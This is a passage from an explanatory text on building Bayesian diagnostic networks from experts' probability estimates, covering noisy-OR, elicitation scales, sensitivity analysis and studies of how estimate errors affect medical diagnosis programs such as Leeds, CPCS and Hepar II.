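To calculate the 91%, you have to take the leak out of the expert's answers. When he said 80% for late pruning, he meant a tree with no other listed cause, but an unlisted cause could still have made it grow. The formula is therefore

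P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − leak) × (1 − p₂)/(1 − leak)…

Forgetting this step would matter little here, since the answer would be 93%. It matters more with many weak causes. If ten causes each have a p of 15% and the leak is 10%, the probability of the effect when all ten are present is 49%, but someone who left the leak in every answer would get 82%. The modeller therefore has to make clear whether she is asking how often the effect occurs when a cause is present or how often the cause produces it.

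Noisy-OR also works for variables with more than two levels. For the loss of fine root hairs, a version of it reduced 18 numbers to 5, and its results differed from the expert's answers by at most 0.15. Henrion calls the two sets of numbers very similar, though 15 percentage points could matter in some diagnoses. The comparison shows only that noisy-OR summarizes this expert's beliefs well, since Henrion didn't check either set against counts of trees.

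The noisy-OR formula fails when causes interact. If two drugs each cause a reaction in 1% of patients, it gives a risk of about 2% for patients who take both, even if the combination is far more dangerous. A modeller needs to ask about such interactions before using the formula.

### Words or numbers?

Henrion's expert usually began with a phrase, such as "a toss-up" or "unlikely". He and Henrion then turned it into a number, generally one of these: 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. The list is finer near the ends, where a small difference in probability is a large difference in odds. It has no value between 0.3 and 0.5, so an expert who thinks 40% has to round.

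Renooij reports that experts dislike writing down numbers, because numbers suggest an accuracy they feel they can't provide. She describes a scale that lets them mark a position on a line with words on one side and numbers on the other:

| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (Almost) certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
| (Almost) impossible | 0% |

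The scale is quick to use, which matters when a network needs hundreds of answers. But people tend to favour the middle of a scale, and on a line divided into equal steps, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are too close together to mark separately. The ends are also ambiguous, because an expert who means "almost impossible" could mark 0%, which the program will treat as impossible.

Two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute used this scale for a network about cancer of the oesophagus. Their interviewers gave up on questions about counts, such as how many of 100 patients with a tumour of a certain shape and length could swallow only liquids. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the specialists often couldn't imagine 100 such patients. So the interviewers described one patient and asked how likely it was that he could swallow only liquids. That question is easier to answer, but it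 no longer refers to a definite group of patients.

Precise definitions help, whichever scale the expert uses. In the apple network, "temporary damage" meant a 25% loss of fruit this year. Without that definition, the expert and an orchard owner could agree that damage was "unlikely" while thinking of different amounts of loss.

### What Bayes' rule can't correct

A program that applies Bayes' rule removes the mistakes people make when they combine evidence. Henrion's pathologist estimated a much larger benefit from treating some typical trees with fungicide than the network calculated from his own probabilities. After going through its calculations, he accepted the lower figure. This is only one case, and his agreement doesn't prove that the lower figure was correct, but it is what you would expect if he knew the separate facts better than he could combine them.

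The program can't remove errors from the numbers themselves or from the arrows. Which errors to expect depends on the input.

Availability mainly affects base rates. If a specialist who sees the worst cases says that the disease in the example affects 5% of people instead of 1%, the program will give a probability of 30% after a positive test instead of 7.5%, even though its arithmetic is correct. Base rates are also the numbers that someone else is most likely to have counted, so the modeller should look for records before asking an expert.

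Experts may judge conditional probabilities by resemblance. A doctor who thinks about how typical a symptom is of a disease may overestimate how many patients with the disease have the symptom. She may also answer the reverse question of how likely the disease is given the symptom. Renooij warns that people who don't know the notation easily lose track of which event is on which side of the vertical bar.

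Experts also like to fill in one row of a table by comparing it with another, as in "10% higher than for the last group". If the last group had 20%, this could mean 22% or 30%, so the interviewer has to find out which. Any error in the first row will carry over to any rows based on it.

Leak probabilities tend to be too low because people forget causes, as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree. The program will then overestimate how likely the causes in the model are. In the apple network, for example, a leak probability of 1% instead of 10% would make late pruning a more likely explanation whenever a tree grew late.

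Overconfidence does the most harm when an expert gives a probability of zero or one. Bayes' rule multiplies, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero, whereas evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 will raise a disease's probability from 1% to 91%. A zero in a conditional probability table has a similar effect. The heart specialists who gave cyanosis no chance of being the main problem in aortic stenosis would have made their program rule out that disease in every baby whose main problem was cyanosis. Some zeros are correct, such as the probability that a man is pregnant, so a modeller should ask whether the expert means "impossible" or just "I've never seen it".

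Errors in the arrows can make the program count the same evidence twice. Two positive results from independent tests raise the probability of the disease to 39%. If the second test always repeats the result of the first, the probability should stay at 7.5%, but a network with no arrow between the tests will still give 39%.

Henrion found a mistake of this kind while building the apple network. Its first version treated cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as independent once you knew the weather records. The expert realized that they weren't, and further discussion showed that both depended on whether the region had actually had cold damage. Henrion added this as a variable, although nobody could observe it directly. An expert who says two findings "usually go together" may be describing a missing variable like this.

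### Which direction should the question take?

MYCIN's rules went from evidence to hypothesis because the program used them in that direction. *A Backwards View for Assessment*, a 1986 paper by Shachter and Heckerman (2013), argues that modellers should usually ask the expert how likely an effect is given its cause, and let the program reverse the answer with Bayes' rule. They developed the argument in *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition* (1987) and called this approach essential for problems that involve uncertainty.

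One of their examples involves two diseases that arise more or less independently. Heart failure often enlarges the heart, which shows on an X-ray, and makes the ankles swell. Nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, also makes the ankles swell and puts protein in the urine, which can make it frothy.

If every variable has two values, an expert who reasons from cause to effect has to give 14 numbers. Most are about a single connection, such as how often heart failure enlarges the heart. An expert who reasons from the three observable findings to the diseases has to consider eight combinations of X-ray, ankles and urine. She has to give three numbers for each, because the diseases are no longer independent. For example, frothy urine points to kidney disease, which would explain the swollen ankles and make heart failure less likely. These 24 numbers are much harder to judge. Another yes-or-no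 finding would double the 24, but it would add only two to the 14 if it depended on only one variable.

Probabilities of effects given their causes are also easier to reuse. If the disease in the example affects 10% of the patients at some clinic, and the test works equally well there, the modeller can keep the test's 80% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate and change only the base rate. The probability of disease after a positive test then rises from 7.5% to 47%. An expert who had supplied that probability directly would have to estimate it again.

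Shachter and Heckerman also say that experts are more comfortable reasoning from cause to effect, which fits what Tversky and Kahneman found. Being comfortable doesn't guarantee better answers, because an expert who can picture exactly how a disease causes a symptom may overestimate how often it does.

Sometimes an expert knows how often an effect comes from a particular cause better than how often that cause produces the effect. A doctor at a chest pain clinic may know very well how many of her patients turn out to have had a heart attack, but have little idea how many people with heart attacks have chest pain, because those without it don't come to her clinic. The modeller would do better to ask her for the first figure and look in someone else's records for the heart attack patients who had no chest pain.

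## How does an error in one input change the conclusion?

A specialist who estimates that a disease affects 5% of people when it affects 1% is off by 4 percentage points. If a program uses her estimate to predict how many people will test positive, the result is 13.5% instead of 10.7%, an error of only 2.8 points. But if it uses her estimate to calculate the probability that someone who tested positive has the disease, the result is 30% instead of 7.5%, an error of about 22 points. An error shrinks when the program reasons from cause to effect, but it can grow when the program reasons from evidence back to a cause.

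### From cause to effect

Suppose x is a cause and y is an effect that can happen with or without it. Then

P(y) = P(x) × P(y|x) + (1 − P(x)) × P(y|not x)

If P(x) is too high by some amount, the first term rises by that amount times P(y|x), and the second falls by that amount times P(y|not x). So

error in P(y) = error in P(x) × [P(y|x) − P(y|not x)]

For the disease and the test, the difference in brackets is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so an error of 4 points becomes 2.8. Henrion points out that this difference can't exceed 1, so the error can't grow. It shrinks unless the cause completely determines the effect.

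In a chain of causes, each step multiplies the error by the difference between the effect's probability with its cause and without it. In the apple network, late pruning can lead to late-season growth, which can lead to cold stress in the orchard and then in the tree. The pathologist put the probability of late-season growth at 80% with late pruning and 10% without it, a difference of 0.7. If the other two steps had the same difference, an error of 20 percentage points in the estimate of how often growers prune late would change the probability of cold stress in the tree by 20 × 0.7³, or about 7 points.

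Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, prove a similar result for variables with any number of values. One of their examples is a well-known teaching network about lung disease, in which smokers are 9 percentage points more likely than non-smokers to have lung cancer. If the modeller gets the share of smokers wrong by 10 points, the predicted share of abnormal chest X-rays is wrong by less than 1 point. They suggest using such calculations to decide which tables need accurate numbers and which can be rough.

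An error in one row of the table changes the prediction in proportion to how common that row's case is. If the expert's estimate of how often sick people test positive is 10 points too high, the predicted share of positive tests rises by 0.1 points, because only 1% of people are sick. The same error for healthy people would raise it by 9.9 points.

The errors discussed so far are in percentage points, but a risk analyst may care more about ratios. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 years, half of all failures cause a leak, and a fifth of all leaks cause a fire. If fires have no other cause, there is one every 10,000 years. If the expert says that the valve fails once in 100 years, the error in annual probability shrinks from 0.9 percentage points for the valve to 0.09 for the fire, but the predicted risk of fire is still ten times too high.

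### From evidence back to cause

Henrion's example of a growing error concerns whether the region around the orchard had cold stress. The weather records make cold stress 95% probable, but nobody has reported any. The pathologist judged the probability of no reports to be 2.5% if there had been cold stress and 95% if there hadn't. The prior odds are 19 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.025/0.95, or 1/38, so the posterior odds are 1 to 2 and the probability of cold stress is 33%.

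If the pathologist had said 10% instead of 2.5%, the likelihood ratio would have been 4/38 and the posterior odds 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Changing one input by 7.5 percentage points moves the probability by 33 percentage points and reverses the conclusion.

This happens because the evidence conflicts. The weather records favour cold stress by 19 to 1 and the lack of reports counts against it by 38 to 1, so the two nearly cancel out. The result is close to even odds, where multiplying the odds by 4 changes the probability a great deal. The same change matters much less if the weather records are neutral or agree with the lack of reports:

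| Probability of cold stress from the weather records | Posterior if the expert says 2.5% | Posterior if the expert says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The small size of 2.5% also matters, because adding 7.5 points makes it four times as large. If the pathologist had been wrong by 7.5 points about the other number, saying 87.5% instead of 95%, the posterior would have risen only from 33% to 35%.

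Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds*, report a similar result for networks in general. If the probability of a conclusion starts at 90% and the evidence raises it further, small errors in the tables can't change it much. If the evidence lowers it, a small error in a number close to 0 or 1 may change it considerably. Unfortunately, a doctor is also most likely to want a program's help when the evidence conflicts.

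### Errors in log-odds

Errors in diagnosis are easier to follow on the log-odds scale, where Bayes' rule is a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

If either the prior odds or the likelihood ratio is wrong by some factor, the posterior odds are wrong by the same factor. The specialist who says 5% instead of 1% makes both the prior odds and the posterior odds 5.2 times too high, whatever the test result. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by 4 likewise multiplies the posterior odds by 4 in every row of the table about cold stress.

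Henrion argues that this is also a better scale for describing how unsure experts are. An expert who might be wrong by 10 percentage points about a probability of 50% is unlikely to be wrong by 10 points about a probability of 1%.

### Random errors and shared errors

A diagnosis often depends on several findings. If they are independent once you know whether the person has the disease, the program adds the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, so it also adds the errors in those logarithms.

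Random errors partly cancel, because some estimates are too high and others too low. For n findings, the typical total error is √n times the typical error for one. But if the expert makes the same error every time, the errors add up to n times the error for one.

Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 99 and a patient has five findings, each with a true likelihood ratio of 2. The posterior odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 99, or 24%. Now suppose the expert's likelihood ratios are wrong by a factor of about 1.41, so that she makes each one either 2.83 or 1.41:

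| Expert's errors | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Three too high and two too low | 31% |
| Two too high and three too low | 19% |
| All five too high | 65% |
| All five too low | 5% |

If each error is equally likely to go either way, the answer will be 19% or 31% in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, and 65% in only one. An expert who always exaggerates will get 65% every time. Slight exaggeration is enough, such as saying 68% and 24% for a finding that occurs in 60% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the cardiologists' probabilities tended to be too extreme.

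The direction of a shared error matters when the findings conflict. Suppose three of the five findings favour the disease, two count against it, and all five are equally strong. The correct posterior is 2.0%. An overconfident expert exaggerates the findings on both sides, so most of her errors cancel and the program calculates 2.8%. But a doctor who is afraid of missing the disease might overstate the findings in its favour and understate those against it. If all five of her likelihood ratios are 1.41 times too high, the program calculates 10%.

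Overconfidence exaggerates the evidence without changing which way it points. This may help explain why Druzdzel and Onisko, in *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models*, found that overconfident numbers harmed a liver diagnosis program less than underconfident or randomly altered ones.

Random errors still do some harm. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues argue in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013, dating from 1996) that such errors matter little if they leave the average answer unchanged. Suppose a disease has a 70% probability, and one program always says 70% while another says 100% half the time and 40% the other half. On average, both give a probability of 58% to whatever turns out to be true. But they acknowledge that this average is not a proper score. The Brier score, where lower is better,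 is 0.21 for the steady program and 0.30 for the erratic one. They also note that they had not tested the systematic biases that psychologists have found.

### Evidence counted twice

If a program counts a finding twice, it squares the likelihood ratio, which doubles its logarithm. Similarly, if an expert gives each finding a ratio of 2.83 instead of 2, the program in effect counts it one and a half times, because 2.83 is 2 to the power of 1.5.

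A network that treats related findings as independent double counts evidence, which makes the program overconfident even if every number in its tables is correct. A modeller who sees overly extreme answers can't tell from this alone whether the expert exaggerated or the network double counted. Asking the expert for more careful numbers will help only in the first case. In the second, the modeller has to change the network's arrows or add the variable that connects the findings.

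### Why zeros are different

No evidence can raise a probability of zero, which is minus infinity on the log-odds scale. But ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, can raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 50%, because together they multiply its odds by 1,024.

*When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a 2002 paper (Chan and Darwiche, 2011), gives an example of how much an estimate of zero can distort a conclusion. In a version of the example adapted to a machine, two independent parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed, and you learn that exactly one of them has. By symmetry, there is a 50% chance that it was part A. But if the expert says that part A never fails, the program will be certain that it was part B. A change of only a tenth of a percentage point in her estimate has moved the conclusion by 50 points.

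If she had said 1 in 10,000 instead, the program would have given part A a probability of 9%. This would still be wrong, but an inspection could correct it. With a zero, the program would still name part B as the cause even if the inspector found part A in pieces, as long as its tables allowed some chance that the inspector was mistaken. If she had given both parts a probability of zero, the program couldn't have given any answer, because Bayes' rule would have required dividing zero by zero.

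The method for adjusting Bayesian networks in *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) doesn't allow zeros among the probabilities it changes, because it uses Chan and Darwiche's distance measure, under which a change to or from zero is infinitely large.

### Finding the numbers that matter

It is hard to tell which errors would matter in a large network, so modellers use sensitivity analysis. They vary one number, keep the others fixed and see how the conclusion changes.

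They don't need to try every value. A posterior is P(conclusion and evidence) divided by P(evidence), and each of these is a sum of products of numbers from the tables. A given number x appears at most once in each product, so both sums are linear in x. The posterior is therefore

(ax + b) / (cx + d)

where a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, prove this on the assumption that the other probabilities in the same row shrink or grow in proportion. For example, if a row is 60%, 30% and 10% and the modeller raises the first number to 80%, the others become 15% and 5%. Three runs of the program are enough to find the whole curve.

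For the disease example, with x as the base rate, the posterior after a positive test is 0.8x / (0.7x + 0.1). The table shows what happens to the answer of 7.5% if one of the three numbers is wrong by 5 points:

| Number | 5 points lower | 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (1%) | (impossible) | 34% |
| Positive tests among sick people (80%) | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Positive tests among healthy people (10%) | 14% | 5.1% |

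The modeller should therefore focus on the base rate and the false positive rate. The share of sick people who test positive has little effect on the conclusion here, although it may be the number a doctor thinks of first.

The effect of an error also depends on how far wrong each number could be. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000) illustrate this in *Sensitivity analysis* with a small made-up network about cancer. The probability that a patient will fall into a coma is four times as sensitive to one number as to another. But the expert is fairly sure of the first number, which she puts between 75% and 85%, while the second could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. As a result, the second number could change the probability of a coma slightly more than the first.

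Most numbers in a network may not affect a given conclusion. Coupé and colleagues examined a patient-monitoring network that contained 571 numbers. Before they entered any observations, only 3 of these numbers could affect the probability they were studying. After they entered a typical patient's observations, 54 could. A modeller who tests a network without entering observations can therefore miss numbers that matter in use.

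Evidence also changes the shape of the curve. Renooij and van der Gaag note that if nobody has observed any direct or indirect effects of a variable, the curve for its numbers is a straight line with a slope of at most 1. In this case, the reasoning runs from cause to effect, and an error in the input can't produce a larger error in the conclusion.

### A limit that holds for every network

Chan and Darwiche found a limit on the effect of an error that doesn't depend on the network. If x is a number in a table and p is any probability that the program computes, then

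change in log-odds of p ≤ change in log-odds of x

ignoring whether each change is up or down. They first proved that the slope of the curve is never steeper than p(1 − p) / x(1 − x). A small change in a probability, divided by p(1 − p), is the change in its log-odds, so this means that the log-odds of p never change faster than those of x. Adding up many small changes gives the limit for a large one.

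The limit applies when a single number for a yes-or-no variable changes, and that number is neither 0 nor 1 before or after the change. Renooij and van der Gaag extend it to variables with more values, as long as the other numbers in the row change in proportion. The limit does not cover errors caused by missing arrows.

Chan and Darwiche's example is a network about a fire alarm. People have reportedly left a building, but nobody can see smoke, and the program gives a 50% probability that someone tampered with the alarm. Raising the base rate of tampering from 2% to 3.6% increases this to 65%. The change raises the prior odds of tampering by a factor of about 1.86, so no other odds in the network can change by a larger factor. The probability of a fire, which was 2.9%, must therefore end up between 1.6% and 5.3%, and the program calculates 2.1%.

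The limit can also tell a modeller how accurate a number has to be. Suppose she wants to be sure that an error in one number won't move the conclusion by more than 5 points:

| Conclusion | True value allowed if the expert says 50% | True value allowed if the expert says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% to 61% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

An expert can give a rough estimate for a probability near 50%, especially if the conclusion is already fairly certain, but small probabilities need much more care. These error ranges are cautious because they have to hold for every possible network, and a particular network may tolerate larger errors.

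Leonelli and colleagues object that measures like this depend too heavily on small probabilities, which often have little effect on decisions. They prefer to measure errors in percentage points. That makes sense when the decision would be much the same whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but for a fire at a chemical plant the difference could determine whether the owner installs another valve.

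### Several errors at once

Varying one number at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, wanted to lower the probability of tampering in the fire alarm network from 2.87% to 1% when there was smoke. Within the alarm's table, this required changing several numbers together. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give a similar example, in which two numbers have little effect separately but a large effect together. They propose treating all the doubtful numbers as uncertain at once and calculating how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the answer, alone and in combination with the others.

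A bias that affects all of an expert's numbers is easy to miss for the same reason. In the example with five findings, correcting any one of the exaggerated likelihood ratios would lower the answer only from 65% to 56%, while correcting all five would lower it to 24%. Treating the errors as independent wouldn't reveal the problem either, because independent errors partly cancel. A modeller who suspects that an expert is overconfident should make all the expert's likelihood ratios less extreme at once and see whether the conclusion still holds.

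## How have systems built on experts' numbers performed?

Sensitivity analysis shows how much an answer would change if an expert's numbers were wrong, but not how wrong they are. Measuring that error requires comparing the numbers, or the program's answers, with data from real patients, which few researchers have done. Others have deliberately added errors to a network's numbers to see how much worse its diagnoses get. These studies reached quite different conclusions, partly because they measured success in different ways.

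### Estimates against records in Leeds

The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain took its probabilities from patients' records. Collecting records is slow, and several researchers at the time thought clinicians could estimate the probabilities instead. In 1972, Leaper and three colleagues in Leeds tested this by running the program on 472 patients twice, once with data from 600 cases and once with estimates from six clinicians. Only the probabilities changed between runs, so any difference in accuracy had to come from them.

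Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999) that the program did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates. The Leeds group concluded that they still needed large surveys of real patients.

In the trial with 304 patients, the version built on records diagnosed more accurately than even the most senior clinicians. In a later study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals, diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with the program, and the rate of operations that found nothing wrong fell by half. The probabilities may not explain all of the improvement, because doctors who used the program also had to fill in a structured form, and Hasman notes that the form itself seemed to improve their diagnoses.

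Records from one hospital may not suit another, a problem that appeared when other hospitals adopted the program. A hospital's base rates differ if local doctors refer different patients to it. Doctors elsewhere also used the same medical terms for different things, which changes the conditional probabilities, and Hasman warns that this could make the program dangerous. The Leeds comparison therefore shows only that experts' estimates did worse than good local data. The choice between an expert's estimates and records from another country is less clear.

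### The cardiologists and 200 babies

The three cardiologists who supplied 999 probabilities for the heart disease program did much better. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared the cardiologists' numbers with the cases of 200 babies whose symptoms other doctors had reported by telephone and whose diseases the hospital later confirmed.

Some of the cardiologists' estimates were very accurate. They had said that, among babies with an underdeveloped left heart, 30 to 40% would grunt and 90 to 95% would have heart failure as their main problem. The actual figures were 37% and 90%. Across 3,944 answers, the average Brier score was 0.12, and the scores for individual diseases ranged from 0.08 (best) to 0.22 (worst).

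Even a good estimate can score poorly if the disease looks different in every baby, so the researchers separated each disease's unpredictability from the cardiologists' errors. Findings varied widely among babies with persistent foetal circulation, in which the blood keeps bypassing the lungs after birth, but the cardiologists knew how much they varied. Some of the cardiologists' worst errors were about diseases that they thought always looked the same. For example, they were certain that the main problem in non-urgent heart disease would be a murmur without symptoms, but this was true of only 11 of 21 babies.

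The most serious problem was the estimates of zero. The cardiologists gave a probability of zero to 3,210 possible findings, and 74 of them (2.3%) occurred. Each of the 74 would have made a program rule out the baby's actual disease. The program would have been certain to miss the right diagnosis in up to 37% of the 200 babies, though possibly far fewer, since one unusual baby may have had several of these findings. Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed treating every zero as a range from 0 to 4%.

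Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that clinicians' estimates did well in their study and badly in Leeds because doctors had studied the symptoms of congenital heart disease more carefully than those of abdominal pain. That is plausible, but the two studies also tested different things. Leaper's group in Leeds compared final diagnoses without identifying the errors in the estimates, while Spiegelhalter's group checked the estimates but didn't use them to diagnose anyone.

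Well-calibrated estimates can still produce bad diagnoses. Suppose two diseases are equally common, and 30% of patients with the first and 70% of patients with the second have a fever. An expert who estimates 50% for both diseases is perfectly calibrated, because half of all these patients have a fever. But a fever should multiply the odds of the second disease against the first by 7/3, and her estimates would leave them unchanged. So the Leeds clinicians could have been as well calibrated as the cardiologists and still have given the program worse numbers for telling diseases apart.

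### Random errors in a liver network

In 1996, Henrion and colleagues treated a diagnostic network's numbers as correct, added random errors to them, and measured how much worse the diagnoses became. The network, called CPCS, covered liver and bile diseases, and its numbers came from frequency weights like those in INTERNIST-1. It was too large to run as a whole, so they used three parts of it, with two, three and four diseases and up to 245 variables.

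They added the errors on the log-odds scale. At the lowest of their three error levels, the typical error was a factor of 10 in the odds, which could turn 80% into 98% or 29%. At the highest, it was a factor of 1,000. They applied the errors separately to the base rates, the leak probabilities and the link probabilities (how often each disease causes each finding).

There were too few real patients for such a large experiment, so the researchers used the network to generate imaginary ones. They revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from the first complaints to the results of biopsies. They ran more than 290,000 diagnoses and calculated the average probability that the program gave to the correct answer about whether a patient had a disease.

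With all the findings and no errors, this average was 97.8%. Errors lowered it, but much less than the researchers had expected from such drastic changes. The main reasons they gave were that random errors can cancel out in an average of this kind, and that the correct posteriors were often close to 0 or 1, where errors have little effect. For example, if the correct probability of a disease is 99.9% and a program's odds are ten times too low, the program still gives 99%.

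Errors in the link probabilities did the most harm. Suppose a disease causes a finding in 80% of patients, and 1% of people without the disease have it anyway. The finding should then multiply the odds of the disease by about 80. If random errors turn the 80% into 98% half the time and 29% the other half, the finding multiplies the odds by 98 or 29, which average to a factor of only 53 on the log-odds scale. The absence of the finding should multiply the odds by 0.2, but with the errors the factor averages 0.13 on the same scale. Both changes make the disease seem less likely than it is, so the program tends to miss diseases.

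Henrion and colleagues concluded that modellers should worry more about including the right diseases, findings and connections than about precise numbers. This advice may be good, but the experiment couldn't test all of it, because the imaginary patients were generated from the network itself and so always fitted its original numbers and connections. The researchers also warned that their networks used noisy-OR, and that other kinds might be more sensitive to imprecise numbers.

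### Hepar II and a different measure

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) repeated the 1996 experiment using Hepar II, a network that diagnoses 11 liver diseases from 61 findings. Three medical experts helped draw the network's diagram in about 50 hours of interviews, but its probabilities came from the records of 699 patients.

As Onisko and Druzdzel added random errors to Hepar II's probabilities, the average probability it gave to patients' actual diseases went up. They think this happened because the errors tended to raise the diseases' low base rates. For example, if the odds of a 1% probability are multiplied by ten half the time and divided by ten the other half, the probability becomes 9.2% or 0.1%, with an average of 4.6%.

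When the researchers looked at individual patients, they saw that the random errors changed which disease came out as the most probable. A doctor needs to know how the true disease compares with the other possible diseases, which the average used in 1996 leaves out. Onisko and Druzdzel therefore counted how often the top-ranked disease was the one the patient had, for Hepar II and for seven other networks that they had built from public medical data.

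By this measure, large errors clearly reduced accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same only while the typical error was below 0.2 on the scale used. An error of 0.2 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.6, for example from 50% to 61% in probability. In Hepar II, errors in the numbers for laboratory tests reduced accuracy the most, probably because those tests are more informative about the disease than an interview or a physical examination.

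The researchers also tested errors meant to imitate overconfident and underconfident experts. In the networks they tested, overconfidence reduced accuracy the least and underconfidence the most. Druzdzel and Onisko had found this with Hepar II in 2008, and the 2024 study extended the finding to the other networks.

The result for underconfidence owes something to the way they created the errors. To imitate overconfidence, they lowered the odds of the smallest probability in a row and gave the difference to the largest. To imitate underconfidence, they lowered the odds of the largest and gave the difference to the smallest. This is what happens to two rows if the odds fall by a factor of about 3.2:

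| Original row | Overconfident version | Underconfident version |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 93%, 7% | 56%, 44% |
| 60%, 30%, 9%, 1% | 60.7%, 30%, 9%, 0.3% | 32%, 30%, 9%, 29% |

In the second row, the overconfident version is almost the same as the original, while the underconfident version turns 1% into 29%. Larger errors can reverse an opinion. If the odds fall by a factor of 10, the row with 80% and 20% becomes 29% and 71%. When the typical error is that large, a row like this reverses more than half the time. A cautious expert might say 60% when she should say 80%, but she wouldn't say 29%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exaggeration does little harm to a program's rankings, but weaker evidence that underconfident experts are worse than overconfident ones.

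Onisko and Druzdzel speculate that people may have developed a tendency towards overconfidence because it does less harm than underconfidence. Apart from the problem with the simulated errors, the harm measured in this experiment depends on counting only the top diagnosis.

### Rounding and zeros

In an earlier experiment, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded Hepar II's numbers instead of adding errors to them (*Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, 2011). The program ranked the right disease first for 59.5% of patients when its numbers were rounded to the nearest hundredth, but for only 29.5% when they were rounded to the nearest tenth.

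Rounding to tenths had left 19% of the numbers at zero, and these zeros caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. When the researchers replaced the new zeros with very small probabilities, accuracy went back up to 58.2%. When they then made every number either almost 0 or almost 1, the program was still right for 47.9% of patients.

MYCIN had also tolerated rough numbers. Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded its certainty factors to coarser and coarser scales, and saw a noticeable effect only with three intervals or fewer.

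An interviewer would therefore probably do better to spend an hour checking the probabilities an expert has set to zero than deciding whether another probability is 70% or 73%. Even careful experts wrongly set some probabilities to zero, as the cardiologists' 74 "impossible" findings show.

### Which measure should you use?

The studies by Henrion and colleagues and by Onisko and Druzdzel both used measures that let some bad probabilities go unpunished. Suppose 100 patients have the same findings, and 70 of them have disease A while the other 30 have disease B. Three programs each give all 100 patients the same probability of A:

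| Probability given to A | Top diagnosis correct | Average probability given to the true disease | Brier score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 52% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 0.21 |
| 99% | 70% | 70% | 0.29 |

The right probability is 70%. The average used in 1996 is highest for the program that exaggerates. All three programs put A first, so they tie on the number of correct top diagnoses. The program with the right probability does best only on the Brier score.

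Overconfidence seemed so harmless partly because raising the probability of a disease that already ranks first, from 70% to 84% or 99%, doesn't change the number of correct top diagnoses.

Developers of newer programs have also evaluated rankings first. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (2022) compares MidasMed, a Bayesian program, with doctors and other online programs on standard case descriptions. Once they had enough data, MidasMed's developers planned to check whether its probabilities were too confident or too cautious.

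A ranking may be enough for a doctor who wants to be reminded of diseases to consider. Hepar II ranked the right disease among its top four for 84.4% of patients, which could be useful even if its probabilities were poor. But a doctor deciding whether to operate needs the probability itself, because she has to weigh the danger of an unnecessary operation against the danger of leaving a patient untreated.

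### Three experts and one ferret

In *Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Cummings, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) describe a one-year-old ferret that had stopped eating. Its owners mentioned that it liked to chew things. The vets suspected that it had swallowed an object and operated, but found only food. The ferret recovered poorly, and its owners had it put down three days after they first brought it in.

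To find out whether the operation had been a reasonable choice, Cummings and colleagues consulted three experts on ferrets who had not been involved. Each expert estimated the base rates of seven possible diagnoses. They then saw the findings from before the operation, such as X-rays and blood tests, and estimated what percentage of ferrets with each diagnosis would have similar ones. At the start, all three thought a swallowed object was the most likely cause, with probabilities from 30% to 60%. Bayes' rule then produced these results:

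| Source of the numbers | Most likely diagnosis | Swallowed object |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | *Helicobacter* gastritis (a stomach infection), 59% | 7% or less |
| Another expert | Lymphoma (a cancer), 92% | 7% or less |
| The remaining expert | Bacterial gastroenteritis, 93% | 7% or less |
| Averages of the experts' estimates | Bacterial gastroenteritis, 52% | 31% |

The experts agreed about many of the individual numbers, yet programs built from each expert's numbers alone would have given different diagnoses, usually with great confidence. Small disagreements grow when likelihood ratios are multiplied. If two experts' ratios differ by a factor of 2.5 for each of five findings, always in the same direction, their posterior odds differ by a factor of about 98. The calculation also treated the findings as independent given the diagnosis, but the X-ray and the ultrasound both showed the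 contents of the stomach, so some of the evidence was probably counted twice.

Averaging the experts' estimates is no more reliable. With the averages, the probability of a swallowed object came out at 31%, although it was no more than 7% with any one expert's numbers. This can happen because the researchers averaged the estimates before multiplying them. Suppose one expert says that two findings occur in 60% and 2% of cases, and another says 2% and 60%. Multiplying either expert's estimates gives a probability of 1.2% for the two findings together, but the average for each finding is 31%, and multiplying those averages gives 9.6%. One expert's very low estimate for a finding can almost rule out a diagnosis, and averaging removes most of that effect.

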